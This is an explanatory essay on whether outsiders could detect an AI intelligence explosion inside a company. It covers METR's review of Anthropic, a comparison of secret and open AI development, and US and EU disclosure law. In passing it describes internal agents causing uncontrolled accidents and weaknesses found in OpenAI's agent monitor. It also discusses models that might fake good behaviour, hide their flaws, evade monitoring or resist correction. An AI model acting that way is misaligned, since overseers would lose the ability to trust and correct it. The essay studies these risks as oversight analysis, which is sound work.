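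Accidents like these reveal that a company has agents able to carry out long and complicated tasks, and that it doesn't fully control them. The first people to find out may be the owners of the affected system, who have no reason to protect the AI company's secrets. But they may not know whose agent it was, because human hackers and customers using a released model can do many of the same things. Even when the company admits that the agent was its own, the accident doesn't show how quickly its research is moving.

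A company that kept its agents away from the internet might have no accidents that outsiders could see, and it might miss some accidents itself. METR reported in October 2026 that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, and had found new weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected systems in use.

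An accident could therefore alert outsiders to an intelligence explosion that might otherwise give no outward warning, but they can't rely on this. Two years could pass without an accident, or one could happen in the first month and outsiders could misread it.

### What companies report

Companies also publish information about their own research. Anthropic issues a long risk report every three to six months, and the one from August 2026 covered February to July. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic used it to disclose a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, which had been its strongest known model. Anthropic had finished training the new model only in July, so the public learned of it about a month later.

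The August report put the risk from automated AI research at "low", as the previous one had. But according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of it on the security blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic was less sure this time because its models were now getting nearly full marks on the tests it had used to judge the risk. When scores are that high, the tests can't show whether the next model is slightly better or far better. The August report also disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of Anthropic's safety filters that the company hadn't noticed earlier, so even an honest report can be wrong about what is happening inside a company.

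Outsiders can sometimes infer more from a single published figure than the company states. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff added eight times as much code per day to its software as they had between 2021 and 2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, concluded that coding agents alone must have made the company's researchers more than twice as productive.

A simple version of the reasoning assumes that code and everything else a researcher does contribute equally to research, and that only the amount of code has changed, rising eightfold. Under the usual economic formula, output then rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. If AI systems need twice as many lines as a person to do the same job, the real increase in code is only fourfold and output doubles. Kwa assumed that the quality of the code and the length needed for a given job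 hadn't changed, and some colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion.

Anthropic has also said that Claude leads 26% of its model research. This is close to a direct measure of whether an intelligence explosion has begun. By that figure, AI systems weren't yet doing most of the research, although much depends on what Anthropic counts as leading. The forecaster Benjamin Todd extrapolated from the company's figures that Claude would lead its internal research by mid-2027.

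Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In early November 2026, in documents filed before selling shares, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

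Companies usually use their filings to warn investors about every risk they can think of, so readers can easily overlook one more. But a false statement in a filing can lead to lawsuits, so filings deserve more trust than remarks in interviews. The wording also gives a company some discretion. The threshold covers expected as well as observed progress, so when a company meets it depends partly on the company's own forecasts.

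### What METR found inside Anthropic

An inspector with access to internal records doesn't have to guess from the outside. METR's staff examined Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, doing the work of about two and a half full-time employees, and held about fifteen interviews. According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

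Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, surveys of its employees, and estimates of how much more efficient its training had become. It withheld a few things it considered too sensitive. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that METR neither requested nor received access to the models themselves, so it relied on Anthropic's own test results.

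The main public measurement is an index that combines a model's scores on many tests. Anthropic adapted it from one designed by the research group Epoch AI. METR compared how fast the scores of successive models rose before and after October 2025. For a model that Anthropic never released, the useful date was the day most employees could first use it.

| Evidence | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
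|---|---|
| Scores of Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same scores, with other choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Scores when models from all developers are included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but possibly nearer 1.3 or 3 |

At 1.9 times the old rate, Anthropic had made almost two years of progress in one year. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The result also depends on assumptions about how hard the tests are, and most of the alternative assumptions METR tried fitted the data about equally well. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or other developers may tune their models more closely to the tests.

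Most of the METR team settled on a roughly twofold speed-up, but some members disagreed. The estimate applies to tasks where it's clear what counts as success. It is less certain that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast at open-ended work, such as deciding which research problem matters.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training hadn't caused the acceleration. It thought other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026. The 80% figure was a guess, and Anthropic's staff had no agreed figure. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now tried many more with AI.

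In informal polls on the company's messaging system, staff who used the best internal model estimated that it made them about twelve times as productive on average. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, shows how this estimate could be consistent with a doubling in overall progress.

1. AI improves through better methods and through more computing power for training. If better methods supply half of the normal growth, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. If they supply two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast.
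2. Finding better methods takes both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments doesn't speed up, tripling the rate of discovery takes nine times as much research labour.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more labour as time goes on.

Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra gets four to nine times for the first two steps and suggests about ten after the third. The calculation is rough, and its closeness to the staff's own answer of twelve could be a coincidence.

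METR also found that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training a model without human help, although researchers described early signs of this. By this report's definition, an intelligence explosion had not begun. METR saw no strong evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next twelve months. It wasn't confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detail.

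Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence that had most informed METR's conclusions. The missing material includes estimates of how fast Anthropic's methods were improving and details of the bottlenecks. METR could disclose that material had been removed and which conclusions depended on it, but it acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

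Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the removals in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints. He accepted that the removals made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. This is a reasonable worry about the methods, but it applies less obviously to all of the evidence on how fast the company was going.

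Other limits came from the arrangement itself. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR could enter only because Anthropic had invited it. A company that wanted to hide an intelligence explosion would not invite outsiders in, so an arrangement like this one can't resolve the concern raised by Stix and colleagues.

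### The August report and its private version

METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's public statements with its internal ones. In the August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its work considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa describes a private version that was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was slightly below two, and it thought the true figure was more likely lower than higher, but it added that the overall speedup might plausibly have exceeded two.

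METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. That is technically consistent with "not yet by a factor of 2", but readers of that phrase might have imagined 1.3 or 1.5. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's verdict that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

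In May, METR (2026) had also criticised the earlier February report, finding that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its conclusion about automated research. Part of Anthropic's case relied on an employee survey with a small sample and overly coarse questions, and previous research had shown that people find it hard to judge how much AI helps them.

The difference between the two versions of the August report was small, and Anthropic need not have meant to mislead anyone, but it mattered because of the threshold of two. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI* that by the time Anthropic reaches that threshold, it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. With those measures tied to the number, a company has a reason to prefer a reading below two, and outsiders who see only the public version can't tell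 how close it was.

### Noticing, believing and acting

Before METR published, anyone measuring the speed of AI progress from outside had to use released models. Epoch AI, for example, used the dates and scores of public releases to test for acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could reasonably have seen steady progress with a single jump at Claude Mythos. With the unreleased models included, that explanation no longer worked, and the estimated speed-up rose from about 1.7 to 1.9.

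Progress at Anthropic sped up in about October 2025. METR published the first detailed outside confirmation in November 2026, with the company's cooperation. If the speedup had been the start of a two-year explosion, outsiders would then have had about eleven months left to intervene.

Outsiders had received earlier warnings, and many had not believed them. In an earlier system card, the document a company publishes about a new model's tests, Anthropic reported that its heaviest users of AI typically felt twice as productive. In a discussion wunan started on the forum LessWrong, one participant replied, "I basically just don't believe it."

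Anyone who knew of METR's 2025 experiment had good reason to ignore what AI companies' employees said about their own productivity. METR had asked experienced programmers to do some tasks with AI and some without. The programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer with it. But the models kept improving, so a finding about early 2025 became a poor guide to late 2026.

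People also discount warnings from AI companies as advertising. On 12 September 2026, as Anthropic prepared for what might become the largest share sale in history, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. A chief executive who says his product is dangerously good may be sincere, but the claim also appeals to investors. An outside group that takes no payment from the company has less of this problem, and METR's report persuaded some people whom similar statements from Anthropic had not.

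Mowshowitz did not expect the acceleration to surprise specialists. People inside the companies had been saying publicly for some time that progress was speeding up, and six weeks earlier Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.5 times or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5. Yet METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who follows the question closely, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. These specialists read everything the companies published and still underestimated the speed-up, so legislators were unlikely to estimate it better.

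People who believe a warning still have to decide what to do about it. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, disagreed with it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could request an outside review of the August risk report, but Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, pointed out that it had not. After METR published, the journalist Kelsey Piper suggested that Congress could subpoena Anthropic for the missing evidence.

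## Whether secrecy makes the project safer

Congress can demand evidence only from a company it knows to ask. Some of the people most worried about AI nevertheless think a careful project should tell outsiders as little as possible, because anything it reveals could help a careless one.

### Time to spend on safety

The argument for secrecy starts with alignment, the work of making an AI pursue the goals its designers intended. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) gives the example of a company that has built a very powerful system but needs six more months to build and test a way of controlling it. The company can take the six months if its nearest rival is two years behind, but if the rival is one month behind, stopping means giving up the lead to somebody who may not stop. The safety method might also make the AI worse, and only a project far ahead could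 accept a safe AI that ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. Sharing code and methods brings rivals closer, which makes it harder to delay for safety or accept a slower system.

Yudkowsky gives a more demanding version in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, written in 2017. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly everything people can.) He expects that for at least a year, the leading project won't be able to safely use its AI to stop others from building dangerous ones. During that time, anyone with a copy could remove its safeguards and cause a global catastrophe. He thinks a public leak would certainly end in disaster. A leak to several intelligence services probably would too, since each would fear the others and at least one would be careless. Even leaked ideas might let somebody build an unsafe AI with a tenth of the labour.

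Yudkowsky wants a project to have trustworthy leaders, closed research, strong security, a commitment to the common good, a deep understanding of how alignment can fail, and enough resources for a lead of a year or more. He describes several levels of each. The levels for closed research and security are:

| Level | Closed research | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Staff can decline to publish a discovery, at some cost to their standing | Strangers can't wander through the building |
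| Improving | A group inside the project understands the need for secrecy and works separately, with the leaders' approval | The project encrypts its data, and the closed group signs secrecy agreements |
| Adequate | Everyone agrees with the secrecy, and people learn only what their work requires | A major government couldn't steal the code unnoticed without an unusual effort |
| Excellent | – | Military-grade protection |

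If two projects merge, the result is only as closed as the more open of the two. Yudkowsky also doubted that a project should seek military-grade protection, because it would be hard to trust any organisation able to provide it. He thought no existing project was adequate in all six respects, so his argument supports secrecy for a kind of project that, in his view, nobody had yet created. A company that was secretive but lacked the other five qualities could not use the same argument.

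In Situational Awareness, a series of essays from 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that American companies must protect both their models' weights and the methods behind them, with the government's help. He is most afraid that China will steal an AI able to do AI research just before an intelligence explosion. China could then start its own explosion, even if it had been far behind, and both countries would race through the most dangerous period. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one or two months would leave no margin for safety, while a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable one, such as six extra months of alignment research at the critical time.

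Aschenbrenner wants AI companies to cut their data centres off from the internet and guard them like military bases. Staff would go through security vetting and work in rooms built to prevent eavesdropping, and several people would have to approve any code before it ran. He cites a security expert who thought that if China made stealing the weights its top priority, it could probably do so even after an all-out private effort to protect them. The expert thought only something close to a government project would bring the chance below 10%. Aschenbrenner is more hopeful about keeping methods secret. Thousands of people had access to the companies' most important secrets in 2024, but he thinks only dozens needed the details of any one breakthrough.

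He also gives a historical example of secrecy working. In 1940 Fermi measured how graphite absorbs neutrons and found that it could work in a reactor, but Szilard and others persuaded him not to publish. The next year the German physicist Walther Bothe got the measurement wrong and concluded that graphite wouldn't work. German scientists turned to heavy water, which was scarce. Aschenbrenner believes this mistake doomed the German bomb project, though the project also had far less money than the American one.

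The same example illustrates a danger of secrecy. Bothe's error lasted because the people who could have corrected it weren't talking to him. A secret AI project that made a mistake in its safety tests would also be cut off from outsiders who could correct it.

### A race between two teams

Secrecy might also stop a company from provoking its rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) studies this possibility with a simple mathematical model of several teams racing to build the first powerful AI.

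Each team has an ability, c, which is a random number between 0 and µ. It chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works safely.

A team gets 1 point if it wins with a safe AI, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster. e measures the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. µ measures how much ability matters compared with taking risks. If µ is 2, the largest possible difference in ability is worth twice as much as giving up every precaution.

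Consider two teams with an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2.

- **Nobody knows any team's ability, including their own.** If both teams are completely safe, each has a 50% chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety to 0.9 raises its chance of winning to 54.9%, but its chance of winning with a safe AI falls to 49.4%. Neither team cuts corners, and the risk of disaster is zero.
- **Each team knows only its own ability.** Each team's best choice is to set its safety at half its ability, so a team with an ability of 1 accepts a 50% risk of disaster if it wins. The more able team wins, and the average risk is 1/3.
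- **Both teams know both abilities.** If the stronger team is 0.4 ahead, it sets its safety at 0.4. With any more caution, the weaker team could win by being more reckless. A team that is at least 1 ahead can be completely safe. The average risk is 5/12, or about 42%.

An AI company knows roughly how good its own systems are, so its realistic choice is whether to hide or reveal its ability. In this example, secrecy reduces the risk from 42% to 33%. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give different results for other values.

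| Teams | µ | Enmity | No team knows any ability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

When µ and enmity are both 0.5, secrecy raises the risk from 67% to 78%. At those values, a team that knows only its own ability never sets its safety above a third, because it has to guard against a rival of unknown ability. By comparison, a team that knows it is 0.25 ahead sets its safety at a half. With five hostile teams and a µ of 2, hiding abilities barely changes the risk.

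Reducing enmity can help much more than secrecy. With two teams and a µ of 2, halving the enmity lowers the risk to 23% even if each team knows both teams' abilities. That is safer than having hostile teams that keep their abilities secret. Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can make trust harder to build. If openness made rivals much less hostile, it could be the safer policy even in the example that seems to favour secrecy.

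These results assume that one team wins everything, every precaution slows a team down, and the teams can't negotiate. They also assume that each team knows exactly how dangerous its own AI is, so outsiders can never help by finding a mistake, and that a team's ability doesn't depend on what others publish or what it steals. We can therefore use the model to study how news about abilities might affect a race, but not to decide whether a company should protect its weights or let outsiders check its safety work.

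Later research also finds that information can help or hurt. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) find that states compete less when they learn that their abilities are far apart, but have more reason to cut corners when they learn that they are close. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two companies choose how fast to advance while both face the same risk of disaster. In the model, hidden abilities make it harder for the companies to keep to a slower pace. This makes sense, since a company has less reason to hold back if it can't tell whether its rival is doing the same.

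An experiment with human players supports the worry about provoking rivals. According to *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players' attitudes to risk did not significantly predict how often they chose unsafe development, once the researchers accounted for each player's position in the race and what had happened so far. News of a breakthrough might therefore make even a cautious competitor reckless. But a competitor that hears nothing might assume it has fallen behind and become reckless too.

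### Whether a small team could know it was right

In 2013 Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser of MIRI discussed who should build a safe AI with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and the researchers Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. In the transcript from Open Philanthropy, Yudkowsky says that nobody else seemed to be solving the problem, so MIRI's mission was to "just go do it". He thought the AI didn't have to come from "MIRI's basement", but whoever built it would have to design it for safety from the start. He had little hope of handing a finished safety method to another project at the last minute.

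Karnofsky thought the problem was too hard for a team that Yudkowsky had picked and trained himself. He wanted it to become an academic field like string theory, with many brilliant people working independently. Yudkowsky couldn't picture everyone knowing how to build a safe AI without someone having learned to build an unsafe one five years earlier. He estimated that specifying the AI's goals was only 10% of the work, and that the other 90% was building the AI to an unusually rigorous standard. Publishing that 90%, he thought, would also teach others to build powerful AI.

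Later events partly support him. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI on people's judgements of its behaviour, partly as safety research. OpenAI later used the method to turn a language model into ChatGPT, which greatly increased commercial competition. But publishing the method also let researchers everywhere look for its flaws, such as its tendency to make models flatter their users.

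In the same discussion, Yudkowsky complained that, unlike computer security experts, people who proposed ways to make AI safe rarely looked for flaws in their own ideas. Steinhardt admitted that his adviser often scolded him for this. Karnofsky answered that a field can be self-critical even if its members aren't, and Yudkowsky agreed that people have an incentive to criticise one another's theories. A secret team loses most of that criticism. It can appoint its own critics, but they work for the same leaders and probably share many of the same hopes.

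Bostrom suggests that this loss would do more harm to safety than to progress. A company soon finds out if its AI can't write a working program, but it may not find out that the AI has the wrong goals until much later. Wishful thinking can therefore last longer about safety than about progress, which makes outsiders more useful for correcting it. He allows for an exception if the team is unusually altruistic and careful, because outsiders might then make it less so. But a team can also be wrong about how altruistic and careful it is.

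Wei Dai, a computer scientist whose ideas about decision theory had influenced MIRI, took the argument further in 2013. He pointed out that the designers of a safe AI would have to make many philosophical assumptions, such as what people's real preferences are, and that the AI might make those assumptions permanent. Philosophers have rarely settled such questions. Several theories that once looked complete turned out to have serious gaps, and no experiment can show a team that its answer is wrong. Dai worried less that MIRI would find no answer than that it would believe a wrong one.

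Yudkowsky replied that philosophical problems tend to have short answers once people clear up the confusion around them. Christiano doubted that designers had to answer these questions, since they could build an AI that left people in control and free to change their minds. This is a good reply as long as people can still correct the AI. AI companies retrain their models often, so few of their choices are permanent. Late in an intelligence explosion, though, an AI might be able to resist correction, which could make a mistake permanent.

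Dai feared that open work on safe AI would also bring dangerous AI closer, because researchers who began with harmless questions would drift towards dangerous ones, so he did not conclude that they should publish everything. Thousands of philosophers working in the open haven't settled these questions either. Outside critics couldn't guarantee that a team had the right answer, but they would make it harder for the team to mistake agreement among colleagues for proof.

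### Kokotajlo's change of mind

In a 2025 essay for the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo explains why he now considers secrecy more dangerous than openness. He used to think that openness would cause an intense race, which somebody would win by cutting corners on safety or using AI to seize power.

He begins with the few dozen people who would have to judge whether a secret project's AI was trustworthy. An equally small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. If the AI behaved well but might be pretending, the group could retrain it to make its thoughts easier to read, but this would take time and money and produce a weaker system. If the AI's research led to a conclusion that embarrassed the people in charge, they would have to decide whether to accept it or retrain the AI until it stopped saying so.

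Kokotajlo worries most about any flaw that leads an AI to stop people from noticing or fixing the flaw. Once an AI is more capable than its overseers and has access to everything, one such flaw could be catastrophic, and he expects a hurried project to produce at least a few. He thinks the most likely result is a dangerous AI that the group believes is safe. He compares this with rocketry, where new rockets still blow up even though engineers have detailed simulations and well-understood laws of physics. AI researchers have no comparable laws for predicting what goals a model will learn.

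He estimates that openness would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem. The lower figure is plausible. If 10,000 outside researchers each spent an hour a week studying the system, they would do as much work as 250 full-time staff, or about eight times as much as a team of 30. The higher figure would require the equivalent of 30,000 full-time researchers.

A secret project might have thousands of AI researchers to help check its system, and they could run more tests than people could. But if they are copies of the system being checked, they may share its flaws or hide them, so people would still need an independent way to check their work.

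Kokotajlo also no longer believes that secrecy would slow down rivals. He expects them to race about as hard as they can whatever the leading company announces, and China's government to learn what is happening through spying, as the Soviet Union did with the Manhattan Project. If he is right, secrecy would deprive a company of outside critics without keeping its work hidden from the rivals it is worried about.

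The claim about spying is more convincing than the claim about racing. A company that already seems to be racing hard could still move more of its chips from customers to research, and it might do so if it had proof that a competitor had begun an intelligence explosion. Openness could therefore speed up rivals, and its advocates have to show that better checking is worth that risk.

Kokotajlo's remaining argument, which applies even if the AI is safe, is that the people who control a secret, vastly superhuman AI could use it to take over their government and eventually the world. They would also face smaller temptations. For example, if they feared that giving up control would put them on trial for reckless decisions, they might ask the AI how to avoid that. Kokotajlo used to think the solution was for good people to build such an AI first, but he now thinks even they would be tempted to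 abuse it.

Yudkowsky's plan would also give a few people enormous power. He expects the first project to use its AI to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one, so its leaders could veto every other use of very powerful AI. He therefore makes trustworthy leadership one of his six requirements. To rate as adequate on it, a project needs a board that wouldn't object if the technical leaders were ready to erase the AI rather than let the board publish it. This protects outsiders from a reckless board but not from reckless technical leaders.

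Bostrom separates how many people make the decisions from whose interests they serve. A singleton could represent many people, and it might prevent disasters that competing powers couldn't, such as the release of an engineered germ that is cheap to make and very hard to stop. A small group could instead use AI to serve itself. He expects openness to make both outcomes less likely in general. But if everyone shared the same research and had enough chips, a small team that added the last missing idea could still win.

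### When a secret lead would buy safety

A secret lead improves safety only if the project can pause without being overtaken. To judge that, the project needs to know how far behind its rivals are. If every company hides its best systems, the leader can't tell whether it is six months ahead or one, and it may decide that a pause is too risky. A company could avoid this problem by knowing everyone else's secrets while keeping its own, but not every company can do this.

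Security measures that protect a company's lead also shorten it. In Aschenbrenner's example, they slow the company's research by 10%. That would lengthen the 24-month explosion in the two-year case to almost 27 months. A company that started three months ahead of an equally fast rival would lose nearly all of its lead before doing any extra safety work. Aschenbrenner replies that every American company should accept the same delay, because progress at 90% speed is better than having China steal everything. That is a good argument for common security standards, but it gives a company little reason to adopt them alone.

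The best time for a pause is also uncertain. If AI made alignment research ten times as fast late in the explosion, a three-month pause then would produce as much research as two and a half years at human speed. An early pause of the same length would produce much less. But a late pause would rely on more capable and possibly deceptive systems, and people might not be able to check their results ten times as fast.

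The leaders would also have to choose safety when the time came. If a company publicly promises to stop until its AI passes a certain test, employees, customers and officials can object if it carries on. Hardly anyone would know if the leaders of a secret project broke the same promise to themselves, and they could persuade themselves that the test was badly designed or that a rival was about to catch up.

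Finally, a pause doesn't stop rivals from reaching the same point a few months later. In Yudkowsky's plan, the leader uses its AI to stop them. *The IAEA Solution* studies a more cooperative arrangement, in which a leader shares some of its discoveries and a rival agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. The rival would have to learn that the leader had something worth the bargain, so the leader would have to give up at least some of its secrecy.

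### What to lock up and what to publish

A company doesn't have to choose between hiding everything and publishing its weights. Kokotajlo now favours a compromise in which the public knows what the best systems can do and can criticise the company's decisions, while scientists can study those systems without receiving the weights. He would like companies to commit to four measures:

- Once their AI reached certain test scores, they would publish the results of their best internal systems.
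- They would give at least 10,000 outside researchers closely monitored access to every model they were still using internally.
- They would publish a safety case, a written argument with evidence that the system isn't endangering the public, and keep it up to date.
- They would let employees criticise the safety case publicly without asking permission.

Much of this is compatible with Aschenbrenner's locked-down laboratories. A laboratory can use guards and encrypted computers to protect a model from theft and still publish its test scores, since the scores don't let anyone copy the model. Bostrom also judges each kind of openness separately. He clearly favours sharing safety methods, provided this doesn't reveal too much else, and generally favours openness about a project's goals and who controls it. He is less sure about publishing a project's abilities, which would help society prepare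 but might intensify the race. His strongest doubts are about sharing code and research methods close to the arrival of very powerful AI.

In practice these categories overlap. When OpenAI announced o1, it kept the details of how it trained the model secret but explained that the model had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a model with similar abilities four months later. Knowing that an approach works can save a rival months of trying others. A company could publish test scores without describing its approach, but outsiders would then find it harder to judge whether the scores were misleading.

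Safety cases, like the evidence Anthropic removed from METR's report, could contain details that would help competitors. Descriptions of how a company monitors its AI might also help hackers, or the AI itself, evade the monitoring. A company could show everything to a group of vetted reviewers and publish their conclusions, along with a list of what it had withheld from the public. The public would have to trust the reviewers, but it wouldn't have to rely entirely on the company.

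Giving 10,000 researchers access also creates 10,000 accounts that a foreign intelligence service could try to use for distillation. The company would need to check researchers' identities and limit how much each account could extract. Tight limits might prevent the long, repeated tests that researchers need to find rare kinds of deception.

The hardest conflict is over what employees may say. Aschenbrenner wants the government to be able to threaten leakers with prison, and surveillance meant to catch spies would also catch whistleblowers. A company could limit its secrecy rules to weights and methods and leave staff free to discuss the AI's abilities and safety. But an employee who thought a training method was making the AI deceptive might have to describe the method to explain the danger.

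## What a two-year local explosion would mean for oversight

An employee's warning helps only if somebody can act on it in time. Yudkowsky asked in 2013 when an AI's actions would outpace governments, which respond in weeks or months, and individuals, who respond in seconds or minutes. A two-year explosion would start slowly enough for both to respond. A government that took three months to make each decision could make eight in that time. But if progress accelerated, three months near the end could bring more change than the first year.

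Even if the AI became visible halfway through, as Hanson suggested in 2008, people would still have to recognise the danger. In Open Philanthropy's 2013 transcript, Yudkowsky says he would be much more optimistic if AI disasters of gradually increasing size came first, so that people could chart them, but he didn't expect that. The accidents of 2026 are closer to such a series than he predicted, and they have had some effect. According to The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, the attack on Hugging Face was one of two developments that hardened Amodei's position before he called for a slowdown.

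### What the law requires

No American or European law requires an AI company to ask permission before it uses a new model for its own research. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, comes closest to covering an explosion inside a company. It applies in full to companies that develop the largest models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Such a company must publish a report on a new model's risks, and how it assessed them, by the day it releases the model.

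The company must also assess catastrophic risk from models it uses internally and send quarterly summaries to California's emergency services office, as Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues explain in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026). The public does not receive these summaries, and the company may set another reasonable schedule for sending them. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. These deadlines would help little if an explosion caused no accidents. The law gives the state no power to halt a model, and the highest fine is $1 million per violation, which a company at the revenue threshold earns in under 18 hours.

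New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would bring it closer to California's law. The act gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those rules since August 2026. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass a threshold of training computation. Companies that have signed the accompanying code of practice also promise to report on each of the most capable models by the time they put it on the market. Charnock and colleagues quote the part of the code on reporting how the company has used the model, including to develop other models.

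It is unclear whether the EU's AI Act covers a model that never reaches the market. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) examines the question clause by clause. The Act covers "putting into service", which includes a provider's own use. But the use must be in the EU, so a company that ran everything in California could argue that the Act didn't apply. The Act also exempts models developed and used only for scientific research, as well as research and testing before a product reaches the market. A company could argue that an AI that builds other AIs qualifies for these exemptions. The counterargument is that the AI is also helping to make next year's product, and a note in the Act's preamble suggests that internal use can be covered when it is essential to something the company sells.

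Fines under these rules can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, far more than California can impose. The Commission can also take a model off the European market, but the company could still use it in an American data centre.

Employees have some protection if they speak out. SB 53 forbids large developers from punishing staff who warn the authorities about a catastrophic risk, and requires them to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. But it doesn't cover going to a journalist, and it protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage such risks, so an engineer who noticed that AI had taken over the training work might not qualify. European whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, but the Act might not apply to internal use, so a breach may be hard to show. Staff at a listed company such as Anthropic can also report misleading statements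 to the financial regulator.

New rules may not have much more force at first. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal for mandatory government tests before release. The testing agency could not block a model, and the company could release it if the agency hadn't finished by a deadline. The institute also worries about the phrase "critical safety incident". Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring companies to report serious cyberattacks, but the definition of what they had to report was still not settled four years later, twice as long as a two-year intelligence explosion would last.

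### What a company should disclose about internal use

Charnock and colleagues point out that neither the Californian law nor the European code specifies which facts about internal use a company must disclose. They propose a list covering the models' capabilities, how the company uses them, its safety measures and its internal rules. The list includes publicly available models if the company also uses them for sensitive work such as AI research. Several of the items would help an agency to recognise an intelligence explosion:

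| What the company would disclose | Why it would matter in an explosion |
|---|---|
| Scores on tests of AI research, for every major update or every 90 days, whichever is sooner | A sudden jump would suggest faster progress |
| The share of internal AI use that goes to models doing sensitive work | A rising share could mean that research was crowding out other work |
| Whether agents usually work unsteered for seconds, minutes, hours or days | Longer periods would mean less human control |
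| The share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews | A falling share would mean that people were leaving the loop |
| Whether the company has tested if a model can fool its monitors | Without such tests, a clean record might only mean that nobody had looked |

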